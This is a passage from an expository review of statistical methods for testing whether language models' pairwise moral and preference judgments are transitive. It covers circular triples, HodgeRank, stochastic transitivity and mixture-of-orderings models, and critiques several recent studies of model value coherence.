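The count doesn't require a search through the triples. In an orderly triple, exactly one item beats the other two, and in a circular triple no item does. An item with $s_i$ wins is the top item in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ orderly triples, so the number of circular triples is

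$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}.$$

The largest possible number is $(n^3-n)/24$ when *n* is odd and $(n^3-4n)/24$ when it is even. The coefficient of consistence compares the two:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

The coefficient of consistence is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. In Mikhailov and Siraj's matrix, items 1 to 5 have 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 wins, so 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6 of the ten triples are orderly and the other four are circular. Five items can form at most five circular triples, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, even though the matrix passes Saaty's test. The four-outcome matrix has a coefficient of 1 whether A/C is 8 or 16.

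A perfect coefficient means little when there are few items. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the six comparisons among four items will avoid cycles 37.5% of the time, because 24 of the 64 possible patterns of wins contain no cycle. With five items, the figure is 12%. Iida uses such probabilities to decide how many circular triples an analyst should tolerate. At the 5% level, the limit is one circular triple for six items and 13 of a possible 30 for nine. This standard is lenient, as the CR is, because both compare the respondent with someone answering at random.

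The coefficient also treats every cycle alike, so a cycle with three ratios of 1.02 lowers it as much as one with three ratios of 5, although the first is close to a three-way tie. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, add that the number of circular triples doesn't always rise as preferences move further from an orderly pattern.

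### Locating the conflict with HodgeRank

HodgeRank uses the sizes as well as the directions. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split each answer into a difference between two scores and a remainder. Applied to logged ratios, the split is

$$l_{ij} = (b_i - b_j) + c_{ij}.$$

The score differences are the part that fits a scale, and the remainders $c_{ij}$ are the cyclic part. The remainders in each row must add up to zero, so an item's positive remainders cancel its negative ones.

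Least-squares residuals meet the same condition, as the derivation of the geometric mean showed. When the respondent has compared every pair, the scores are therefore the logs of the row geometric means.

The sum of the squared logs also splits exactly between the two parts. The cyclic part accounts for less than 1% of the total in the four-outcome matrix, but 54% in Mikhailov and Siraj's. The latter's CR of 0.083 does not reflect this large share, because all the ratios are close to 1 and even large relative conflicts among them are small in absolute terms.

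To find the source of a conflict, a researcher can compute the triangle discrepancy for each triple, $t_{ijk} = l_{ij} + l_{jk} - l_{ik}$. The four-outcome matrix has four triples:

| Triple | Indirect path minus direct answer | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 + 2 − 3 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 2 + 4 − 6 | 0 |
| A, C, D | 3 + 2 − 6 | −1 |
| B, C, D | 2 + 2 − 4 | 0 |

A/C is the only comparison in both conflicting triples. It is the direct answer in the first and part of the indirect path in the second, so an A/C answer that is too low by 1 would produce exactly this pattern of 1 and −1. The same pattern would arise if A/C were right and the answers for death over blindness and death over flu were both double what they should be, but that would require two errors instead of one.

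The remainder for any answer is the sum of its triangle discrepancies divided by the number of items:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k t_{ijk}.$$

For A/C, both discrepancies are −1 when the triples start with A and C, so the remainder is −2/4, or −0.5. The remainders are the log residuals from the geometric-mean fit. The largest one points to A/C, but the fit has also spread some of the error over four answers that may be correct, so the triangles are worth checking.

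A matrix can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle of preferences, as the four-outcome matrix does. A cycle appears only where the remainders are large enough to overturn the differences between scores, which happens most easily among items of similar value. In the cycle of 1.2s, all three scores are equal, so the remainders alone determine the preferences. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a large group of gourmets may have no settled order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still agree that the second three foods are better than the first three. A model's moral ratios could likewise contain cycles among injuries of similar severity and nowhere else.

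Checking triangles can miss a conflict when answers are missing. If a study asks only for A/B, B/C, C/D and D/A, no three outcomes have all their comparisons, so there are no triangles to check, but the four answers can still form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues use the term "harmonic" for the part of the conflict that can't be found by checking triangles. This part disappears when the study covers every pair.

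### Circular triples in language models' judgments

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted circular triples in judgments about who needs help most. They used three small open models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and a version of Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion). The models decided which of two households seeking homeless services in St. Louis was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients staff should see first. The data comprised three sets of households (single adults, families and young people), with 325 to 698 households in each, and one set of 500 patients. The models compared every pair in samples of 30 cases and 40% of the pairs in the full sets.

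The coefficient of consistence ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93. In sets this large, roughly 2% to 5% of triples were therefore circular, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each comparison. The prompts allowed the answer "Tie", which the coefficient does not account for. Vulnerability and medical urgency are partly questions of fact, so the figures may not apply to ratios of moral value.

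Pokharel and colleagues also examined how the share of circular triples changes as a set grows. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the standard model of noisy comparisons, each item has a score, and mistakes are less likely when two items' scores are further apart. If the scores are evenly spaced, nearly all circular triples involve close neighbours. The number of circular triples then grows in proportion to the number of items, *n*, while the total number of triples grows with $n^3$, so doubling the set cuts the circular share to about a quarter. For the language models, the share stayed roughly constant. The researchers concluded that the models' errors do not depend on the distance between items in the way the noise model assumes.

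The design of the test doesn't support this conclusion. The smaller sets were random samples from the full ones, so a random triple from a smaller set is also a random triple from the full set. The expected share of circular triples is therefore the same at every size, whatever process produced the answers. Data simulated from the noise model would show the same flat line, because neighboring cases in a random tenth of a set are about ten times as far apart in rank. The predicted fall occurs only when new cases extend the range of scores. A better test would compare triples of closely ranked cases with triples of distant ones. Earlier research that Pokharel and colleagues cite found more cycles among items of similar quality, which is what the noise model predicts. The flat line is still useful, because it means a small random sample gives a fair estimate of how often a model's judgments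 are circular.

Their other main finding is that the most consistent model isn't necessarily the most repeatable. They ranked each full set twice, from two independent samples of its pairs, and measured repeatability with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Llama had the highest coefficient of consistence on all four sets, while Qwen had the highest repeatability on all four and the lowest consistence on three. Some of the gaps in repeatability are tiny, such as on the emergency cases, where all three models scored between 0.895 and 0.897. The gap for families is more convincing, with 0.930 for Qwen and 0.880 for Llama.

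A study of a model's values needs to measure both how often the answers form cycles and how well they repeat across runs, because only a cycle that recurs across runs can be attributed to the model rather than to a particular run. A judge that shuffled the items before each run and answered according to the shuffled order would never produce a cycle, but it would give a new ranking each time. A judge with fixed circular preferences would give the same answers in every run, but they would never fit a scale.

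### What to do about a cycle

AHP analysts are usually advised to ask the respondent to reconsider, but they normally do this only when the comparisons fail the CR test, so they never raise a cycle that passes. With a language model, a researcher can repeat the three comparisons in new conversations and in both orders. This remedy assumes that the errors vary from one conversation to the next. If single answers vary by a typical factor of 1.35, the average of the logs of a hundred answers has a standard error of 0.03. The log of 1.2 is 0.18, or six standard errors, so if the averages still show a cycle in which each item beats the next by a factor of 1.2, it is not sampling noise. Pokharel and colleagues' warning that extra data won't fix inconsistent comparisons applies to comparing more pairs, but repeating the same pairs can remove cycles that come from noise.

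Siraj and colleagues found that combining a group's matrices does not necessarily reduce ordinal inconsistency. If each wording of a question acts like a different group member, the average over wordings may contain a cycle that none of them produces alone. A researcher who finds a cycle in the average should therefore look for it within each wording first.

Allowing ties makes sense if the cycle arose from a forced choice between near-equals. In a ratio comparison, the model can already answer 1, though a prompt can say so explicitly. But ties can create new conflicts. A respondent might call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer A to C, which is natural if each item is slightly better than the next and only the larger gap is noticeable. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) counts such triples as inconsistent and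 extends the coefficient of consistence to include them. Among four items, at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be with ties, for example when a respondent prefers item 1 to item 2 and item 3 to item 4 but ties every other pair.

A researcher could also show the model its three answers and ask which one it would change. This is a fair way to find a person's slip, but with a model it assumes that the revision reflects a judgment about the outcomes, when the model may just be picking any change that makes the numbers agree. If it does reflect a judgment, the model should choose the same answer to revise when the three appear in a different order, and the revised preference should also appear in new conversations that don't mention the cycle. A researcher could also take three consistent answers, falsify one, and see whether the model picks out the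 false one.

A more mechanical remedy is to reverse as few answers as possible to remove the cycles. This assumes that most answers are right and a few are backwards, as in Iida's eight-item example. Finding the smallest set of reversals is very slow when there are many outcomes, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues prefer a least-squares fit. With ten outcomes, though, a computer can check all 3.6 million possible orders.

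There may be more than one way to remove the cycles, and the choice can change the ranking. Mikhailov and Siraj remove every cycle from their matrix by reversing the two answers that put items 4 and 5 above item 3, which makes item 3 rank first. Reversing the two answers that put item 3 above items 1 and 2 also removes every cycle, but item 3 then ranks last. Both repairs change two answers with ratios of 4 to 3, and both leave the same sum of squared log residuals. The procedure starts with the answer that differs most from its indirect comparisons, so whether item 3 ranks first or last depends here on the difference between scores of 1.12 and 1.06.

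*Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations* (2019) weights each reversed preference by the size of its ratio, so that weak preferences are given up before strong ones. The method guarantees a unique solution if no two cycles share a comparison and each cycle has a single weakest ratio. Neither condition holds in this matrix, so the method can't determine where item 3 belongs.

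A partial order avoids that choice by reporting only the part of the ranking that the answers support. Here it would rank items 1, 2, 5 and 4 in that order and leave item 3 unplaced. Okahara and colleagues propose two summaries for data with cycles. One sorts items into ordered blocks, as finely as the evidence allows, and the other keeps the individual preferences that have enough support. Both limit the expected share of preferences reported in the wrong direction. They tested the method on dominance contests between animals, where each contest has a winner, so using it on a model's repeated moral choices would be a new application. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose between them.

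The last option is to leave the cycle in the record. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles can be a real feature of the data rather than errors, for instance when someone judges by several criteria at once. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a model of human preferences for training language models. Such models usually give each response a single score, which makes cycles impossible, but this one adds a separate cyclic component. With a small language model, Gemma-2B, the addition raised performance on a standard test of preference models by 1.23%. The gain is modest, and a more flexible model might fit better even if the cycles in the data were mostly noise.

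When diagnosing a model's values, the safest choice is to leave the cycle in the record, because every repair removes some evidence. The record should include the average ratio and its standard error for each comparison in the cycle. A cycle with three average ratios of 1.02 may effectively be a tie, but if all three averages are 3 and this persists across orders and wordings, no single scale can describe the model's answers about those outcomes.

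## Noise, several orderings or no ordering

Inconsistent answers have three main explanations. A model may have one scale and apply it with random error. It may have several orderings, each of them transitive, and use a different one each time. Or it may have no ordering, so each answer depends on the particular pair in the question. Studies that test these explanations on language models ask for choices ("which is worse?") instead of ratios, so they analyze how often a model makes each choice.

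### Transitivity for choices that vary

Suppose a model compares preventing blindness with preventing deafness in many separate conversations and picks blindness 70% of the time. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of picking *i* over *j*, then $p_{ij}$ is 0.7 here. Conditions called stochastic transitivity extend the idea of a ranking to choosers like this. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

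$$\text{if } p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } p_{ik} \ge \tfrac12,$$

so the majority choices never form a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more:

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

A single scale implies the strong condition if every item has the same amount of noise. The probability of a choice then depends only on the gap between the two items' scores, and the gap between the first and third items is at least as large as the gap within either adjacent pair.

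A mixture of orderings implies a different limit. No ranking can put blindness above deafness, deafness above the loss of a hand, and the loss of a hand above blindness. Each ordering in the mixture therefore agrees with at most two of these three preferences, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 2:

$$p_{ij} + p_{jk} + p_{ki} \le 2.$$

The same limit applies to the reverse cycle. With three items, a mixture of orderings can produce any probabilities within both limits.

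| Blindness over deafness | Deafness over hand | Blindness over hand | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | no | no | no |

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a set of choices can meet weak transitivity without meeting the mixture condition, and vice versa. Its two examples are the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the probabilities 1, 1 and 0.5.

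A mixture can therefore produce a cycle, but only one with small majorities. If a model draws equally often from the orderings blindness–deafness–hand, deafness–hand–blindness and hand–blindness–deafness, each preference in the cycle gets a two-thirds majority. If the three majorities in a cycle average more than two thirds, neither a mixture nor a single scale can explain it.

### What repeated calls can separate

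If a model picks blindness over deafness 60% of the time, a run of 20 answers will put deafness ahead about 13% of the time. Errors like this can make the model's preferences look cyclic when they aren't, but they almost never happen in a run of 2,000 answers. More answers give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but they don't make the model's choices more consistent.

Averaging repeated ratio answers shrinks a conflict caused by noise, but not a persistent discrepancy. Noise could therefore explain the factor-of-two conflict over how death compares with a broken leg between single answers, but not between averages of a hundred.

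Averaging repeated calls also doesn't remove position bias unless the calls use both orders. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) estimates separate error rates for when the better text comes first and when it comes second. If both rates are 10%, the two orders disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and are both wrong 1% of the time. The two rates were generally similar for the six models tested, so a fixed preference for one position explains little of the error in those text comparisons. Position matters much more in the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied.

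### The case for a single scale

Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known case that language models have one scale. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome *i* has an average utility $\mu_i$ and its own noise level $\sigma_i$. The distance between two outcomes is the gap between their averages, measured in units of their combined noise:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}.$$

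The cumulative normal curve then turns this distance into $p_{ij}$, the probability of choosing *i* over *j*. A distance of 0 gives 50%, and a distance of 1 gives 84%.

The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, collecting ten answers for each order in which a pair could be presented. They used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs to fit an average and a noise level for each outcome, choosing many of the pairs because the outcomes seemed close in value or had few comparisons so far. On other pairs, the scale fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted the preferred outcome 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random.

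The fit was more accurate for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between its accuracy and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The figure for GPT-4o is about 2.5%, if the paper's log probability of −1.61 is in base 10. The researchers also trained simple linear predictors to estimate each outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. These did little better than chance for a model with 1 billion parameters, but came close to the accuracy of the fitted scale for one with 70 billion.

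These results are hard to explain if the larger models have no ordering of the outcomes. But the accuracy figure measures only whether the scale predicts which outcome a model picks, and many of the outcomes are far apart in value, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth and receiving a ceramic coffee mug. The scale could predict a model's choices between such outcomes even if the model had no settled order among outcomes of similar value. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend with model size needs checking on newer ones.

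### The case for several orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that the inconsistencies are too structured to be noise around one ordering. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The two factual tasks asked which city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on dilemmas for driverless cars. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders.

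The first test measures how far the answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. For each triple, the shortfall is the amount by which $p_{ik}$ is below the larger of $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$, or zero if it isn't below. To see how much shortfall a single ordering would produce, the researchers scored each item by its average win rate, fitted one rising curve that turns the gap between two scores into a choice probability, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The real answers had a significantly larger shortfall than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, even within a single wording and presentation order. The size of the excess varied widely. The median was 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter.

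### Does the test exclude unequal noise?

Chawla and colleagues say their test covers Mazeika and colleagues' model, but the test assumes the same noise for every item. If each item has its own noise level, choices based on a single scale can violate strong transitivity. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and noise levels of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. The first beats the second 92% of the time, and the second beats the third 60% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the first to beat the third at least 92% of the time, but the third outcome's utility varies so much that the first beats it only 69% of the time.

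The test therefore rejects equal-noise scales, such as the one that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits, with every noise level fixed at 1, to measure the coherence of models' preferences. It doesn't reject the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Unequal noise can't produce a true cycle, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Recurring cycles like this one are evidence against any single scale. A conclusive study would need to show that they are more common than sampling error would produce under a scale with unequal noise.

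### How well mixtures predict

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the mixture draws one ordering and picks an item according to the gap between the two items' scores in that ordering, or sometimes picks one of the two at random. They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single scale with equal noise for every item, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They did not compare the mixture with a single scale whose noise varies by item, so we don't know whether several orderings would predict better than one ordering with some unstable items.

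Their estimates of the number of orderings also show that rejecting a single equal-noise scale does not establish a mixture. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the fit gave essentially all the weight to one ordering, even though the first test had rejected a single ordering for the same data. Something other than a mixture must explain the violations in those cases, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, the fit gave an effective 4.89 orderings, close to the maximum of five. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five.

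Several orderings may not mean several value systems, because they also appear in the factual tasks. City populations have one correct order, yet four of the seven models needed at least two orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and contrast it with the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas. But the statistics look the same in both cases, so a mixture of orderings fitted to moral choices could also reflect confusion about particular items.

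Some of the moral orderings are easier to interpret. The fit to human answers gave 59% of the weight to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Several orderings are unsurprising in the human answers, which came from many people, but more surprising within one model. The researchers note that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they inferred.

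### A test on moral violations

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two one-sentence scenarios is morally worse. The scenarios came from a published set, and each describes a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or avoiding physical harm. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers built six blocks of scenarios, from most to least severe, and presented each block in two orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total.

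The results contain no sampling noise because they were calculated from the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the first token of each answer. This method required running every model without reasoning and excluding Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities. Models can reach different conclusions when they think before answering, so the results may not hold for models that reason.

Each choice set went through three tests. A set weakly fits one ordering if every majority choice agrees with a single ranking, and firmly fits it if every choice agrees with that ranking at least 90% of the time. In the third test, a program checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce all 21 probabilities.

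| Sets that passed, out of 12 | One ordering, weakly | One ordering, firmly | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five models, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues emphasize how few sets passed the stricter tests, but 36 of the 60 sets had no cycles. A respondent who tossed a coin for each of the 21 pairs in a set would avoid cycles only 0.24% of the time, so the choices in most sets followed some order.

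Something other than moral content often determined the models' choices. Each model saw each severity block once in each presentation order, which gave 30 comparisons between orders. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks. In Grok's most severe block, the reversal changed the answer for 20 of the 21 pairs, so the model must have picked the same numbered position both times. Both of Grok's sets of answers for that block still passed the weak test, and one was its only set to pass the firm test. If a study lists its pairs in a fixed sequence, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfect ranking and pass all three tests. Transitive choices are therefore evidence of a moral ranking only if the ranking stays the same when the presentation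 order changes.

The mixture test has the opposite problem, because it can reject choices that are almost perfectly ordered. For example, probabilities of 0.999 for blindness over deafness, 0.999 for deafness over hand, and 0.99 for blindness over hand describe a very firm ranking. But the sum for the cycle is 0.999 + 0.999 + 0.01 = 2.008, just over the limit of 2. At least three sets that firmly fit one ordering failed the mixture test. GPT-5.2 gave the same firm ranking for both presentations of the fourth block, but only one presentation passed. Someone who applies one ranking with slightly different error rates for different pairs would fail in the same way. The paper doesn't report how large a misfit the test tolerates, so it is hard to tell how many of the 47 failures were this close.

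### How averaging can create an ordering

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture test on every separate set. All four averaged rankings put physical harm first and disloyalty last. They say that these rankings match none of the models' separate choice sets, but their table shows that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same one it gave in both presentations of the fourth block.

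Averaging sets of probabilities can create a ranking even when none of the sets has one. Suppose that in one presentation order the probabilities are 0.9 for blindness over deafness, 0.9 for deafness over the loss of a hand and 0.4 for blindness over the loss of a hand, which form a cycle. In the other order, the same three probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, which form the reverse cycle. Both sets also break the mixture limit. But all three averages are 0.65, which satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity and ranks blindness first, deafness second and the loss of a hand third.

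An average of several mixtures of orderings is itself a mixture, so averaging can create a fit to a mixture but never remove one. Averaging can either create or remove weak transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

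Order effects matter for the single-scale evidence because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both presentation orders before fitting their scale. They argue that order effects reflect indifference when a model has to choose. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it changed its choice when the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000. Averaging turns a constant "A" into a 50% preference for each option, and it improved predictions for other pairs across many models.

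That explanation works well for close comparisons but is less convincing for Grok's most severe block, where it would mean the model was indifferent between nearly all seven violations. These included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, which people had rated 3.6 for wrongness on a five-point scale, and an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans, which they had rated 2.8.

An averaged ranking could still reflect a real tendency that order effects hide in the separate sets. The agreement between four models suggests this, although physical harm may have come first partly because its scenarios were rated more severe than the disloyalty ones in every block. Researchers could test for such a tendency by averaging five of the severity blocks and checking how well the average predicts choices in the sixth.

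### How consistent people are

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes people whose choices between gambles formed cycles. The gambles were arranged in a series in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. Some people chose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, because the chances looked almost equal, but chose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. This is an example of the third explanation, because the rule for choosing depends on the pair and isn't based on a ranking. Chawla and colleagues say that comparing options on several dimensions could also cause cycles in language models, but they tested only mixtures.

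Researchers dispute how often people's preferences are really intransitive. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani write in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2023) that violations of transitivity have been documented regularly. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. A person who draws on several transitive orderings can make majority choices that form a cycle, so a cycle alone doesn't prove intransitive preferences. Wasson and colleagues cite a later study in which people's moral judgments of the same seven principles were also transitive under suitable models of varying choice.

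A stricter test for language models may explain why people appear to have moral rankings and models don't. Researchers estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, so a fair test has to allow for sampling error and will overlook small violations. They can read a model's probabilities directly, so a violation of a fraction of a percent may count as a failure. A fairer comparison would simulate a limited number of answers from each model's probabilities and apply the human test to those.

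Training may also affect transitivity. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally satisfied transitivity, and that violations occurred only in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions.

### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues conclude that a mixture of orderings often describes a model's choices better than a single ordering does, but Wasson and colleagues find little evidence for mixtures. The two groups use the term "random utility" differently, which partly hides their disagreement. Chawla and colleagues use it for one set of scores with equal, independent noise, while Wasson and colleagues use it for any mixture of orderings. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) treats equal-noise models as special cases of such mixtures.

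The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted also belongs to this broader family, so choices that followed it exactly would pass Wasson and colleagues' test. Choices that followed Mazeika and colleagues' scale with unequal noise would pass too, since each draw of utilities puts the outcomes in some order. The 47 failures are therefore evidence against the exact form of both models, at least for those questions.

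The two results are still compatible, because the studies tested mixtures against different standards. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than one equal-noise scale, which it can do even if it is wrong. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture reproduces every probability, and small errors can make it fail. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. Pooling can create a mixture, so some of the inferred orderings may come from a wording or an order instead of a set of values.

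A model that answers without reasoning computes the same first-token probabilities every time it is given the same prompt, so it can't randomly pick an ordering before it answers. Its probabilities can only resemble those of a mixture of orderings, perhaps because it learned from writers who disagree. A model that reasons first can settle on one consideration in one conversation and a different one in the next. Some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reason before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 14B.

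A study could separate these possibilities by testing the same items with and without reasoning, analyzing each wording and presentation order separately, and comparing how well the answers fit a mixture of orderings and a single scale with unequal noise. It could also group the answers by the consideration that decided them in the model's reasoning, such as protecting the young. If the model draws on several orderings, the choices within each group should form a ranking, and the rankings should differ between groups. If cycles are as common within the groups as in the full set of answers, a mixture is not the cause.

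### What ratios can add

Ratio answers allow a sharper test, though no study seems to have used it. Suppose a model draws equally often from three scales, each perfectly consistent:

| | Blindness | Deafness | Loss of a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Scale 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Scale 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The answers for blindness over deafness are then 2, 1/4 and 2. Two thirds of them favour blindness, and the other two comparisons work the same way, so the majority choices form a cycle. The median answers also form a cycle, with a ratio of 2 at each step. But the geometric mean of 2, 1/4 and 2 is 1, so every entry in the averaged matrix is 1 and the matrix is perfectly consistent.

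On any consistent scale, the logged ratio is the difference between two logged weights. Averaging these differences across several scales gives the difference between the average logged weights, so a mixture of consistent scales leaves no triangle discrepancy in the averaged logs, as long as the model draws each scale at the same rate for every pair. If a discrepancy remains after hundreds of calls, neither noise nor a simple mixture can explain it. It could still have other causes, such as rounding to favoured numbers, or a pair of outcomes that makes one scale more likely than usual.

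The individual answers are also worth keeping. Noise around a single ratio should produce one cluster of answers, while the mixture in this example would produce two, at 2 and 1/4. A researcher who saved only the geometric mean would see a tie between blindness and deafness, although the model never gave that answer.

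## Whether ratios agree with other ways of asking

A model could answer every ratio question consistently and still have no scale that applies to other kinds of question. Suppose its answers give weights of 64 to death, 16 to blindness, 4 to a broken leg and 1 to a week of flu, so that preventing a death is worth 16 times as much as preventing a broken leg. If those weights measure value, they should also predict the model's answers to questions that don't mention ratios. The model should say that a health service should pay about 16 times as much to prevent a death as to prevent a broken leg. It should also choose to prevent 20 broken legs rather than one death, provided that value grows in proportion to number.

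Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2009) point out in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement* that AHP rests on Stevens's theory of ratio scales, which had known flaws in its original form. In the newer theories they apply to AHP, the number a respondent states may be a distorted version of the ratio the respondent has in mind. This is a reason to check stated ratios against other ways of asking.

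Health economists use a format based on quantities, the person trade-off, in which respondents say how many people in one group would have to benefit to match a benefit to another group. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of health gains at different ages, includes the same consistency condition under the name cardinal transitivity. The answers for ages 10 against 20 and 20 against 30 should predict the answer for 10 against 30. The protocol treats comparisons between formats more cautiously. In earlier research, rankings more often changed steadily with age, while opinion surveys more often favored equal treatment, so a mismatch between formats is weak evidence about the quality of someone's answers.

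### A stretched scale or a different one

Two formats can give different numbers and still agree on most of what matters. Let $l_{ij}$ be the logged ratio from the matrix, and let $v_i$ be the value a model gives outcome *i* when asked about it alone. A researcher can then fit

$$\log v_i - \log v_j = k\,l_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

If *k* is 1 and the errors $e_{ij}$ are small, the formats agree. If the model instead rates the four outcomes at 80, 40, 20 and 10 out of 100, each ratio of ratings is the square root of the corresponding ratio in the matrix. Then *k* is 1/2 and every error is zero, so the formats differ only in spread. Large errors would be more serious, because no value of *k* would reconcile the two sets of answers.

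Showing a model several outcomes together can greatly widen the spread of its ratings. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports ratings of monetary gains and losses from £0.20 to £12. When each amount had its own prompt, nine models' ratings grew as a power of the amount, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of the models also rated all the amounts in one prompt, and their exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.87–0.98. A £12 gain rates only 2.3 times as high as a £0.20 gain with an exponent of 0.2, but 55 times as high with an exponent of 0.98. A ratio question always shows two outcomes side by side, so it could easily produce a wider spread than separate ratings do.

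The same experiments contain a disagreement that stretching can't remove. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains about four times as intensely as small losses. A respondent who chose by those ratings should accept an even chance of winning £1 or losing £2. But when a gamble's expected value was below that of the sure option, Gemini took the gamble in no more than 10% of trials. Across the models, losses and gains had roughly equal weight in choices, and a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the sums of money did.

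### Two checks on prices

Ford and colleagues compared formats in more detail, using dollar amounts. They gave six models a short description of a user's priorities, such as keeping the fare low. In one format, the models estimated the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, they were given two priced offers and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

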